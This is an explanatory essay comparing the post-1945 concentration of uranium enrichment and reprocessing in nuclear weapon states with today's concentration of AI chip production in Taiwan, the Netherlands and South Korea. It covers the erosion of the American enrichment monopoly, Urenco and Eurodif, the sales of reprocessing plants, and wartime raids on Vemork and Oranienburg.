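# Nuclear supply held by weapon states and AI chip supply held in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

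## What a supply chokepoint is and where these ones are

Nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence both depend on goods that very few plants in the world can make. For about 25 years after 1945, most of the plants that produced bomb material and enriched uranium, which most power reactors burn, were in states that had nuclear weapons or were building them. The United States dominated sales of reactor fuel outside the Soviet bloc, and its government could refuse a customer without consulting anyone else. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. It uses machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and joins the chips to memory that comes mainly from South Korea. None of these three places has nuclear weapons. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force.

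Writers on AI policy often compare the AI chip supply chain to the nuclear one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the mining and enrichment of uranium ore into reactor fuel or bomb material with the fabrication of raw materials into chips, which then train a model. It adds that a chip is where the processing happens, so it resembles a centrifuge (a spinning machine that enriches uranium), and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. On that reading, a chip factory corresponds to a factory that makes centrifuges. This affects a supplier's leverage, because a reactor operator has to keep buying fuel, whereas a chip keeps working for years after its maker stops selling. The chip seller's leverage comes mostly from obsolescence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes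 that chips go out of date within years or even months, so a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying.

### Four questions about a plant

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few producers can perform and that buyers cannot replace for years. Specialists in nuclear trade use the word a little differently. *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade* (Viski and Stewart, 2018) considers the goods a state would need to secretly build, say, an enrichment plant, and calls an item a choke point when its supply falls well short of demand. Under either definition, spare capacity and the time a newcomer needs to start producing matter as well as the number of producers.

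The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call it a "chokepoint effect" when a state that controls a hub in a network denies others access to it. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* applies their idea to Taiwan and concludes that the island runs the most sensitive factories in the chip chain but controls few of the chain's chokepoints. Both can be true because four questions that discussions of chip supply often treat as one are separate: who owns a plant, whose territory it stands on, whose law governs its sales, and who could reach it by force.

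The host state is where the plant stands, and its forces would have to defend it. A controlling state decides, through law or pressure, who may buy the product, and it can be far from the plant. The United States claims this authority over many foreign chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. Ownership, location and control can involve different states, as they do at TSMC's factory in Nanjing. A Taiwanese company owns the factory, but it stands in China and needs US permission for much of its equipment, and China could seize it with a small police force.

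### Enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel at 3 to 5%, and bombs use about 90%. The two forms behave alike in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by their small difference in weight. American plants in 1965 did this by turning the uranium into a gas and pumping it through long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Later plants spin the gas in centrifuges. A plant that has enriched uranium to reactor grade has already done more than half the separation work for a bomb. This is why inspectors care about "breakout time", the shortest time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, and why, as Sastry and colleagues note, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear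 weapons have concentrated on enrichment capacity.

Reprocessing is another route to a bomb. A running reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also be used in a weapon. Operators of a reprocessing plant cut up the used fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium with solvents, working by remote control behind thick walls because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Power companies don't need this service, since they can store used fuel and buy fresh. Withholding reprocessing therefore only closes off a source of plutonium, while withholding enriched uranium can eventually shut down a customer's reactors. Enrichment and reprocessing plants were also hard to buy. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union between them blocked that route to the bomb.

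### One AI chip from start to finish

An AI processor begins as a design. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, draws the circuits but has no factory of its own, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon, the wafer, by lithography: a machine projects light through or off a patterned plate and focuses the shrunken image on a light-sensitive coating. The limit on how fine the print can be, a formula that appears in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, is

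smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ stands for everything else that engineers can improve. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres; extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5. With k₁ at 0.3 and typical values of NA (1.35 and 0.33), the older machine can print features of about 43 nanometres in a single exposure and the EUV machine about 12. A chipmaker without EUV has to build up each fine layer from several exposures, which takes longer and ruins more wafers.

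ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, but its monopoly does not cover the older machines that still print most layers in chips. Sastry and colleagues mention analysts who think these older machines could also replace EUV for high-end chips, at a significant loss of efficiency. Some parts of an EUV machine come from outside the Netherlands. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers and develops its projection optics with Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company.

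The machine goes to a leading-edge fab, a factory that makes chips with the newest processes. Workers there deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it, expose it, develop the pattern, etch away the excess, sometimes bombard the surface with ions, strip the coating and start again on the next layer. ASML says making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

TSMC's share of this work depends heavily on how the market is defined. The most recent figure, 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which relies on the research firm TrendForce. This figure covers contract chipmaking of every generation and leaves out companies that make their own chips in their own plants. For 2025 as a whole, Focus Taiwan put TSMC at 69.9% and Samsung, the runner-up, at 7.2%. TSMC claims 40% for that year of a broader market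 it calls Foundry 2.0, which adds packaging, testing and making the patterned plates, and includes all companies that make their own non-memory chips.

None of these figures covers only the leading edge. TSMC counts chips made at 7 nanometres or smaller as "advanced", and they brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025, but that is not its share of the world's advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other foundry has competitive volume at those generations. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was still months away.

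Those figures are for a company, but the host-state question needs figures for Taiwan as a whole. Liu cites a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission that Taiwan made around 92% of the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometres) and had about 21% of the world's total chipmaking capacity. TrendForce's figures for 2023, reported by the trade news site Evertiq, are lower. Taiwan had nearly 80% of foundry capacity for the EUV generations, and 68% if "advanced" starts at 16 or 14 nanometres. On that broader definition, the United States had 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%, and TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to fall to 60% by 2027. AI processors fall under the narrower definitions, where Taiwan's share is highest. Even for those chips, the 2023 figures are probably now too high, because TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production of 4-nanometre chips at the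 end of 2024.

An AI processor calculates faster than ordinary memory can feed it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically, and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) gives their shares of revenue for April to June as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron of the United States. These shares cover every generation on sale, mostly the fifth, HBM3E, as the sixth was only starting to ship in quantity. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. The estimate is rough because Bernstein worked from export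 statistics for the Korean provinces where the two firms produce and package the memory. Both firms rely on plants in South Korea, and together they had about 83% of the market in April to June.

The processor and memory must then be joined into one unit. In CoWoS, TSMC's version of advanced packaging, the processor and several HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring, which is mounted on a base that connects to the rest of the computer. Capacity is a better measure of this step than the usual market figures, which don't separate it out (TSMC's 40% share of Foundry 2.0 combines it with chipmaking). Galen Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, compared with 165,000 wafers for its 3-nanometre process. Nearly all of this packaging happens in Taiwan, though in 2025 TSMC announced plans for two advanced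 packaging plants in the United States.

### Counting the suppliers

Belfield compares the nuclear and chip chains by counting manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of exporting states whose members, according to the US government's *Nuclear Suppliers Group & Regimes*, apply common lists of controlled goods through their own national laws. One list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Each item on it has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to a 2019 count by Doyle, while many steps in the chip chain have a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

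The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than today's trade in nuclear components, but only about as concentrated as uranium enrichment was in 1965, when the American monopoly had roughly a decade left. Dual-use nuclear goods are mostly components and machine tools. One example is the vacuum gauge, discussed in Project Alpha's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014). Some kinds of uranium enrichment could falter without it, and chip factories use it too. Governments paid little attention to such goods until 1991, when they discovered how much of its weapons programme Iraq had built from imports, a history that the American laboratory paper *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks* recounts. Some manufacturers are based outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and King's College London's *Commercial producers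 of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) counts them. In 1965, reactor owners outside the Soviet bloc had only one large seller of enriched uranium, the United States.

| Case | Who owns the plant? | On whose soil? | Whose law decides sales? | Who could reach it by force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US enrichment, 1965 | The US government, through its Atomic Energy Commission | United States | United States | Soviet missiles could destroy it; no army could seize it |
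| EUV machines | ASML, a listed Dutch company | Netherlands, with optics from Germany | Netherlands, under American pressure, and US export rules | Russian missiles; China has no army within reach |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, with shares traded in Taipei and New York; Samsung and Intel at smaller volume | Mostly Taiwan, some in South Korea and the United States | Taiwan, and the United States through the foreign direct product rule | China, by missile, blockade or landing |
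| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung; Micron third | Mostly South Korea | South Korea, and the United States through the same rule | North Korea and China, chiefly by missile |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work at other packaging firms | Mostly Taiwan | As for the fabs | China, as for the fabs |

In 1965 a single government owned the enrichment plants, had them on its own territory, wrote the law on sales and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack on them. The United States has legal authority over much of the AI chip trade, but the companies answer first to other governments, and Belfield accepts that American export controls depend on those governments' cooperation.

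The hosts also differ in how exposed they are. The Netherlands belongs to NATO and is far from China. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, but its neighbour North Korea is hostile and has nuclear weapons. Belfield counts Taiwan as an ally too, but Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, its defence treaty with the United States lapsed in 1980, and the United States has made no binding promise to fight for it. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and TSMC's main factories are on the coast facing it. Some argue that the world's need for those factories deters an attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". The American enrichment plants needed no such protection because no opponent could have seized them.

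## How the nuclear powers held enrichment and reprocessing, and lost their monopoly

The American monopoly on enrichment grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and made its explosive by both enrichment and reprocessing. Its engineers at first preferred centrifuges for enrichment. After several exploded, they settled in December 1943 on gaseous diffusion, which uses porous barriers, according to Bannink's 2020 history of the European company Urenco for the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. Between 1944 and 1955 the United States built three diffusion plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. They needed about 6,000 megawatts of generating capacity, roughly 1% of the American total, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a 1983 study for the US Congress by Mahrenholz and Quasebarth. Few other states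 could have afforded such plants in the 1950s.

### Secrecy, 1943 to 1953

The American government first tried to keep the technology to itself. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to pass nuclear information to third parties without each other's consent. In 1946 the Americans proposed to the United Nations that nuclear energy be put under international control, but they meant to keep their own bombs until the controls were complete, and the Soviet Union wanted all bombs abolished first. The Atomic Energy Act of the same year barred sharing American nuclear information with any other country, including Britain. *A history of non-proliferation efforts* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1983) describes a covert American attempt to gain control of all the world's workable uranium ore. The Americans gave up after several years, partly because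 ore turned up in many more places than expected.

None of this stopped the Soviet Union from testing a plutonium bomb in 1949, or Britain from testing one in 1952. Britain's reactors ran on natural uranium, so it had a bomb before it had an enrichment plant. Secrecy did slow British enrichment, because the United States refused to help with the diffusion plant at Capenhurst. Because highly enriched uranium was scarce, British scientists designed a hydrogen bomb whose trigger used only plutonium, and it worked in 1957.

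### Cheap fuel, with inspectors

By 1953 the secrecy protected little, because the Soviet Union had its own enrichment plant and several European countries had started civilian programmes. That year, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered American help to any country that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and a new Atomic Energy Act made the help legal in 1954. Enrichment technology stayed secret. According to SIPRI, this was because a country with its own enrichment plant could make bomb material and would no longer depend on American fuel, a dependence the American government wanted to preserve.

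A government that wanted American reactors or fuel signed an agreement for cooperation. It promised to use the supplies only for peaceful purposes and admitted American inspectors to check, a system called safeguards. Its power companies could then send natural uranium to an American plant, pay a fee that only had to cover costs, and get reactor fuel back. A government that broke its promise risked losing the next delivery. The United States also did not let customers reprocess used fuel made from uranium it had enriched, which, Bannink notes, was almost all enriched uranium at the time. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth describe the purpose of the business as control over what customers did with the fuel.

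Cheap fuel helped the United States keep its hold on enrichment. The American plants could produce far more than the weapons programme needed, and the military budget had already paid for them. Even around 1980, American enrichment cost 20 to 30% less than European enrichment, according to *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983), the book that contains SIPRI's history.

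France wanted an enrichment plant but lacked the know-how and the money. In late 1954 it began talks with Britain about a diffusion plant like the one at Capenhurst. The talks collapsed in early 1955 after the American government objected, citing the Quebec Agreement. France then pressed its partners in Euratom, the nuclear community that six European countries were founding, to build a plant together. The United States responded by offering Western Europe plentiful, low-priced enriched uranium, and interest in an expensive joint plant faded. In 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy agreed to share the work on a plant in France, but Charles de Gaulle rejected the deal when he came to power in 1958 because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to a bomb.

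In 1960 France started building its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, against strong American opposition. American officials had hinted that they might supply uranium for French weapons instead. The plant came into operation between 1964 and 1967, and its uranium went into the trigger of the first French hydrogen bomb in 1968. The American offer had delayed a joint European plant by more than a decade, but it did not stop France, which was willing to pay a high price for independence.

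The Soviet Union treated its own allies much the same way, supplying reactors and fuel but not enrichment technology. The exception was China, where Soviet engineers helped build a diffusion plant until Moscow ended the cooperation in 1959. China finished the plant without them and in 1964 exploded a bomb made of enriched uranium. SIPRI found no further Soviet exports of enrichment technology up to 1983.

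### When the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union was the first to break the American monopoly on supplying enrichment to the West. France contracted to buy Soviet enrichment in March 1971, and *The Soviet uranium industry and exports of nuclear materials and services* dates the first Soviet deliveries to the West to 1973. By 1975 the Soviet Union supplied 8.8% of the enriched uranium in the nine-country European Community. After the French contract, the United States offered to help Western Europe build a multinational plant with American diffusion technology. Europeans were sceptical, and disputes within the American government ended the offer.

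American decisions then drove more customers away. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the plants, stopped taking new orders for four years because existing orders had filled its future capacity. By the time orders resumed, Congress had tightened the terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear plants and to get American consent before reprocessing the fuel or passing it on. These terms were also to apply to existing agreements, with two years to renegotiate them.

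American leverage was greatest while buyers had no other supplier, but using it led customers who disliked the conditions to look for alternatives. Spain, which was in a dispute with the United States over fuel, bought a share in a French-led plant. Japan kept its large American contracts but developed its own centrifuges, judging that a plant covering a third of its needs would be enough to protect it against trouble abroad. South Africa, which depended on American enrichment for its future reactors and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a pilot plant.

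Enrichers measure their output in separative work units (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to separate the two kinds of uranium. A plant that does 1,000 tonnes SWU a year can supply about eight large reactors. The shares below are calculated from the capacities Krass lists. The 1970 figures use the American plants' original size, before the upgrades of the late 1970s, and are based on the assumption that Soviet capacity was already at the level Western analysts estimated a decade later.

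| Plants | About 1970, tonnes SWU a year | Share | January 1981, tonnes SWU a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17,050 | 60–68% | 25,300 | 59–64% |
| Soviet Union | 7,000–10,000 | 28–35% | 7,000–10,000 | 18–23% |
| Eurodif, in France | none | – | 6,000 | 14–15% |
| Older British and French diffusion plants | 700–1,000 | 3–4% | 700–1,000 | about 2% |
| China | 180 | under 1% | 180 | under 1% |
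| Urenco, at Capenhurst in Britain | none | – | 200 | 0.5% |
| Urenco, at Almelo in the Netherlands | a pilot plant of 25 | 0.1% | 200 | 0.5% |

The Soviet figures are probably too low. Krass knew of one diffusion plant in Siberia, but Bannink dates Soviet investment in centrifuges to 1957, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2002 that Russia had up to 20,000 tonnes of capacity at four centrifuge sites. Estimates from the time also differ on the European share. The Christian Science Monitor's January 1981 article *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel* gave the two West European companies nearly a third of world capacity, about twice what Krass's numbers imply. The newspaper's shares add up to more than 100%, and it may have counted plants still under construction.

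Outside the communist countries, the American share of capacity fell from about 95% to 78% over the decade. Its share of sales fell later, because new plants take years to fill their order books. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth estimate that the United States still met at least 70% of the non-communist world's needs throughout the 1970s, and 60% by 1983. The end of the monopoly can therefore reasonably be dated to 1971, when a buyer could first buy elsewhere, or to the end of the decade, when many did.

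By 1981 the United States had lost enrichment business, mostly to France and the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons. About 99% of the world's enrichment capacity was still in states with nuclear weapons that year.

### Almelo and Eurodif

The small Dutch plant brought industrial-scale enrichment to a country without nuclear weapons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed centrifuges. In 1960 the United States classified its centrifuge research and asked the three countries to do the same. The Dutch government declared its programme a state secret the next year. The three governments pooled their work in a treaty signed in Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970. Their company, Urenco, was to sell enrichment independently of the United States.

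The treaty, published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), sets up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government, and the company must carry out its directives. The committee decides everything unanimously, so each government can veto exports of centrifuges and enriched uranium, transfers of the technology outside the three countries, and the locations of the company's major plants. The governments also undertake not to help any state without nuclear weapons to get them, and to keep the company from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs. After ten years, any of the three can leave on a year's notice.

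The first pilot plant at Almelo started up in November 1970, and commercial plants opened at Capenhurst and Almelo in the autumn of 1977. West Germany's pilot plant was also at Almelo, about 25 kilometres from the German border, because enrichment on German soil was politically too sensitive. Urenco opened a plant in Germany, at Gronau, in 1985. Centrifuges use about 5% as much electricity as diffusion, and a company can add them a few at a time, so a country no longer needed a large power supply to start enriching.

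A Brazilian order soon tested the veto. In 1976 Brazil, a military dictatorship outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, asked Urenco for 2,000 tonnes SWU, about a tenth of the company's contracted deliveries. Britain and West Germany had few objections. The Dutch government thought the guarantees against military use were too weak, and 45,000 to 50,000 people demonstrated in Almelo in March 1978. Britain and West Germany threatened to end the cooperation in 1981, the earliest date the treaty allowed. In June 1978 the Dutch parliament agreed to the sale, provided that sufficient guarantees were in place by the first shipment. In 1981 Urenco announced that it would supply Brazil from Capenhurst, in Britain, which required no Dutch export licence and so left the Dutch government with much less control over the sale.

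Eurodif, which France launched in 1973, kept the technology under French control. It built a very large diffusion plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, and needed partners to share the cost and guarantee sales. Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden took shares, but Sweden soon withdrew and Iran took over its 10% in 1975. The partners were entitled to part of the output but had no access to the process. Production started in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Work on Iran's reactors stopped after the revolution, so Iran had a stake in the plant but no power reactors to use the fuel.

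### Reprocessing and enrichment plants for sale

Meanwhile, European companies had started to sell whole plants. France contracted in 1975 to build a reprocessing plant in South Korea and in 1976 to build one in Pakistan, and Taiwan acquired an option on another. West Germany agreed in 1975 to provide Brazil with reactors, a fuel factory, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant. The Germans had wanted to include centrifuges, but the Dutch government made clear it would veto this. They instead sold Brazil their own jet-nozzle process, which separates uranium isotopes by forcing a gas through sharply curved channels. Both France, which had nuclear weapons, and West Germany, which did not, were willing to export technology that the United States and the Soviet Union withheld.

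The sales alarmed the American government, especially after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. American officials concluded that inspections were not enough. A country with a modern reprocessing or enrichment plant could make a bomb soon after deciding to, even if inspectors had found nothing wrong until then. They asked France and West Germany to cancel the sales, but both resisted, and the Americans then pressed the buyers. Congress passed a law directing the government to cut off military and economic aid to countries that supplied or received such plants.

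South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plans, while Pakistan and Brazil refused to. SIPRI attributes the South Korean and Taiwanese decisions to their heavy reliance on the United States for security. About 40,000 American troops were stationed in South Korea, where North Korea had overrun most of the country in 1950. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States and no other strong ally against Beijing. If either government had lost American protection at the start, it would have spent the years needed to develop a bomb exposed to the enemy it wanted the bomb to deter. The American threat to withdraw protection was also easy to believe, because the United States was already reducing its commitments in Asia.

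Pakistan had less to lose. It had fought India in 1965 and 1971 without American troops on its side, and India had since tested a nuclear device. Brazil didn't need American forces to protect it from any neighbour. Dependence on American fuel doesn't explain the difference, because Brazil had an American reactor on order too, and by 1976 it could also ask Urenco for enrichment.

Four cases are too few to settle the point, and even in the two that resisted, pressure on the seller eventually had an effect. In 1978 France proposed changing the design to leave the plutonium mixed with uranium, but Pakistan was not interested. The last French technicians left in 1979. Pakistan went on alone with a reprocessing plant about a tenth of the planned size, and was also building a centrifuge plant from designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands. Brazil's programme slowed for reasons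 of its own. Krass records a small experimental enrichment cascade under construction there, but Bannink, writing almost forty years later, reports that Germany delivered one reactor and neither of the two sensitive plants.

Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, also began meeting in London in 1975 to coordinate, in the group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France stopped new exports of reprocessing plants in 1976 and West Germany followed in 1977, though it kept its contract with Brazil.

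### Did it matter that weapon states held the plants?

For a quarter of a century almost every enrichment plant stood in a state with nuclear weapons, and the number of states with the bomb stayed small. The history only partly supports the idea that the location of the plants explains why.

Four more countries built bombs during that period: the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The first three started with plutonium, which an enrichment monopoly does not control, because a country can make it in reactors that run on natural uranium. China used enriched uranium, but from a plant that another weapon state had helped to build. India's 1974 nuclear test also used plutonium. SIPRI judged that Atoms for Peace delayed the spread of enrichment plants for a time, but that the reactors it spread around the world increased the risk of more bombs.

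But these were arguably the hardest cases, large countries with strong scientific establishments that were determined to have the bomb. The monopoly may have mattered more for countries that never got that far. West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden all bought American fuel under American conditions, and none of them built a bomb. But the first three also had American military protection, and all four joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, so it is hard to say how much the fuel conditions contributed to their restraint.

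Weapon states were also not reliably stricter as suppliers. France sold reprocessing plants to countries that the United States thought dangerous. In the dispute over Brazil, Britain, which had nuclear weapons, wanted to go ahead, while the Netherlands, which had none, held out for tighter guarantees. The sales to South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory even less well, since the United States was not the host, owner or seller of the French plants and did not license their export. It was able to stop the sales because it protected the customers. American nuclear weapons mattered indirectly, as part of what made that protection worth keeping.

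### From seller to buyer

Nuclear weapons did not help the American enrichment plants commercially, and the plants were already doing poorly by the early 1980s. Krass had found American enrichment cheaper than European, but in 1983 Mahrenholz and Quasebarth reported that the government had to charge $140 per SWU to recover its costs, while foreign suppliers charged $100 to $120. Electricity made up about 85% of the cost of diffusion, and electricity prices had risen. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, spent $5 billion developing centrifuges and then cancelled them in favour of laser separation. It and its successor spent another $2 billion on lasers before giving up around 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

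In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads, diluted to reactor grade, over 20 years. USEC, which had taken over the American enrichment plants, bought the material and resold it to power companies. Wald argues in *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* that the deal helped Boris Yeltsin's Russia and kept USEC in business, but put off the question of what would replace the old plants. The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998. By 2001 USEC's own plants provided only 12% of the enrichment that American utilities received. American trade rules at the time kept out ordinary Russian enrichment but let in the warhead uranium, on which the country depended.

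USEC closed the last American diffusion plant, at Paducah, in 2013, and went bankrupt before it had built a replacement. By then there was a new centrifuge plant in New Mexico, but it belonged to Urenco and used European technology. This was also a problem for the weapons programme. Bannink writes that American policy requires uranium for military use to come from American plants with American technology, and in 2020 no sizeable plant met that requirement.

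When the warhead deal ended in 2013, American power companies kept buying from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts Rosatom's capacity at 27,100 tonnes SWU a year in 2022, about 44% of the world total. Urenco had 29%, China's state producer 14% and the French company Orano 12%. In 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress set a timetable for banning Russian enriched uranium, with exceptions where there is no substitute. An executive at Centrus, the company that emerged from USEC's bankruptcy, told Wald that without Russia the market would be "savagely undersupplied". Centrus has since opened a small centrifuge plant in Ohio with government support, and Congress has set aside $2.72 billion to rebuild the industry.

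## Nuclear supply sites that were seized or bombed

The American enrichment plants lost customers but were never attacked, unlike some other parts of the nuclear supply chain. The earliest such case was in Norway, a small neutral country. In 1940 the only plant that made heavy water in quantity was at Vemork, in the country's southern mountains. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. In a reactor it slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction and produce plutonium. Graphite can do the same, but German physicists tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work, which left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway.

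### Vemork, 1940 to 1944

Norsk Hydro, the company that owned the plant, made fertiliser there. It used electricity from a waterfall to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Ordinary water splits slightly faster than heavy water, so the water left behind becomes richer in deuterium. Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so concentrating it takes a great deal of electricity, and Norsk Hydro had a surplus. In January 1940 the German chemical company IG Farben, which owned part of Norsk Hydro, wanted 100 kg of heavy water a month, but the plant could make only 10 kg.

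Before Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, French military intelligence agents persuaded Norsk Hydro's director, Axel Aubert, to lend France the entire stock of heavy water, 185 kg. They took it to France through Oslo and Scotland, and a cargo ship carried it to England when France fell that June. Germany captured Norsk Hydro's plant intact but got none of this heavy water.

After Germany captured the Vemork plant, it still needed years to make enough heavy water for a reactor. A reactor required about 5 tonnes, which would have taken more than four years even at 1.2 tonnes a year, the figure usually given for the plant's capacity. Hans Suess, who advised the Germans on heavy water, thought the plant needed at least five years to make a militarily useful amount.

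The British sent engineers in two gliders to destroy the heavy water plant in November 1942. Both gliders crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors and strengthened the plant's defences. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain crossed an icy gorge, entered through a cable tunnel and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroying more than 500 kg of it. All of the commandos escaped. The Germans repaired the plant by April but lost several months of production.

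On 16 November 1943, 143 American bombers dropped 711 bombs on Vemork, and at least 600 missed. The raid still did more lasting damage than the commandos had, because it convinced the Germans that more raids would follow. They abandoned production and prepared to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. On 20 February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers. Most of the barrels held water that was only 0.5 to 1% heavy water. The whole cargo contained about 500 kg of pure heavy water, a tenth of what one reactor needed.

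The attacks probably did not prevent a German bomb. Germany's leaders had decided against an all-out bomb programme in 1942, and historians generally think the country would have remained far from a weapon even with all the heavy water Vemork could make. The lost heavy water did hold back reactor research. The last German experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, came near a chain reaction but had too little heavy water and uranium to sustain one. Allied planners in 1943 could not know how far behind the Germans were.

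### Oranienburg, March 1945

Germany had also taken uranium from its neighbours. It gained the mines at Joachimsthal when it annexed the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. In 1940, near Brussels, it found large stocks of refined uranium from the Belgian Congo. The Auer company processed uranium for the German programme at its works in Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew about the Oranienburg works by mid-1944. By the end of that year, captured papers had convinced him that the German bomb project was far behind and no danger to the United States. But the works lay in the area the Soviet army was going to occupy, where his search teams could not reach them, so he recommended destroying them from the air.

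*Ein erster Schritt zum Kalten Krieg?*, by Schüttmann and Schnatz, reconstructs the raid from American air force records. On 15 March 1945, 612 bombers dropped about 1,500 tons of high explosive and 178 tons of incendiaries in half an hour. The attack order named only the railway yard, which ran through the works, and a heavy raid on the army headquarters at Zossen the same day helped to hide the purpose. The American air commander in Europe, Carl Spaatz, had his staff choose the target, the fuses and the line of attack, which the Eighth Air Force normally decided. Thousands of the bombs had fuses that delayed the explosion by one to 12 hours. Schüttmann and Schnatz ask whether the planners hoped to kill specialists during the clean-up, but they found no document that settles it.

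According to Groves, the raid destroyed every part of the plant above ground, but a Soviet commission reached the works on 21 April and began shipping out the remaining stock of very pure uranium oxide. Soviet teams later took whatever equipment was still usable and 125 tonnes of thorium compounds. They also took Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed the company's uranium work, and several of his colleagues to the Soviet Union, where his group helped build a new uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Schüttmann and Schnatz conclude that the raid reduced the amount of material the Soviets captured but did not seriously delay their bomb.

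Oranienburg is the closest nuclear precedent for proposals to destroy TSMC's factories before China could capture them. Bombing wrecked the buildings, but the Soviet Union rebuilt the process using surviving material and the people who knew how to run it.

### China, 1963 and 1964

The American government next considered attacking another country's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, as China approached its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. That September, Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, discussed dropping commandos from Taiwan on Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that the aircraft would get through.

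In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, studied options for attacking China's nuclear plants, including an open American air attack with conventional bombs, an attack by Taiwan's air force, and sabotage by agents or parachuted teams. He advised against a strike unless China had already started a wider conflict. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, and a strike would only delay its development. The United States also could not be sure it had found all the plants, and an attack might start a larger war.

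His doubt about the intelligence was justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and underestimated the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Soviet engineers had helped build. When China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, the fallout showed that it had used uranium-235. A strike on the suspected plutonium site could have missed the source of the bomb's uranium.

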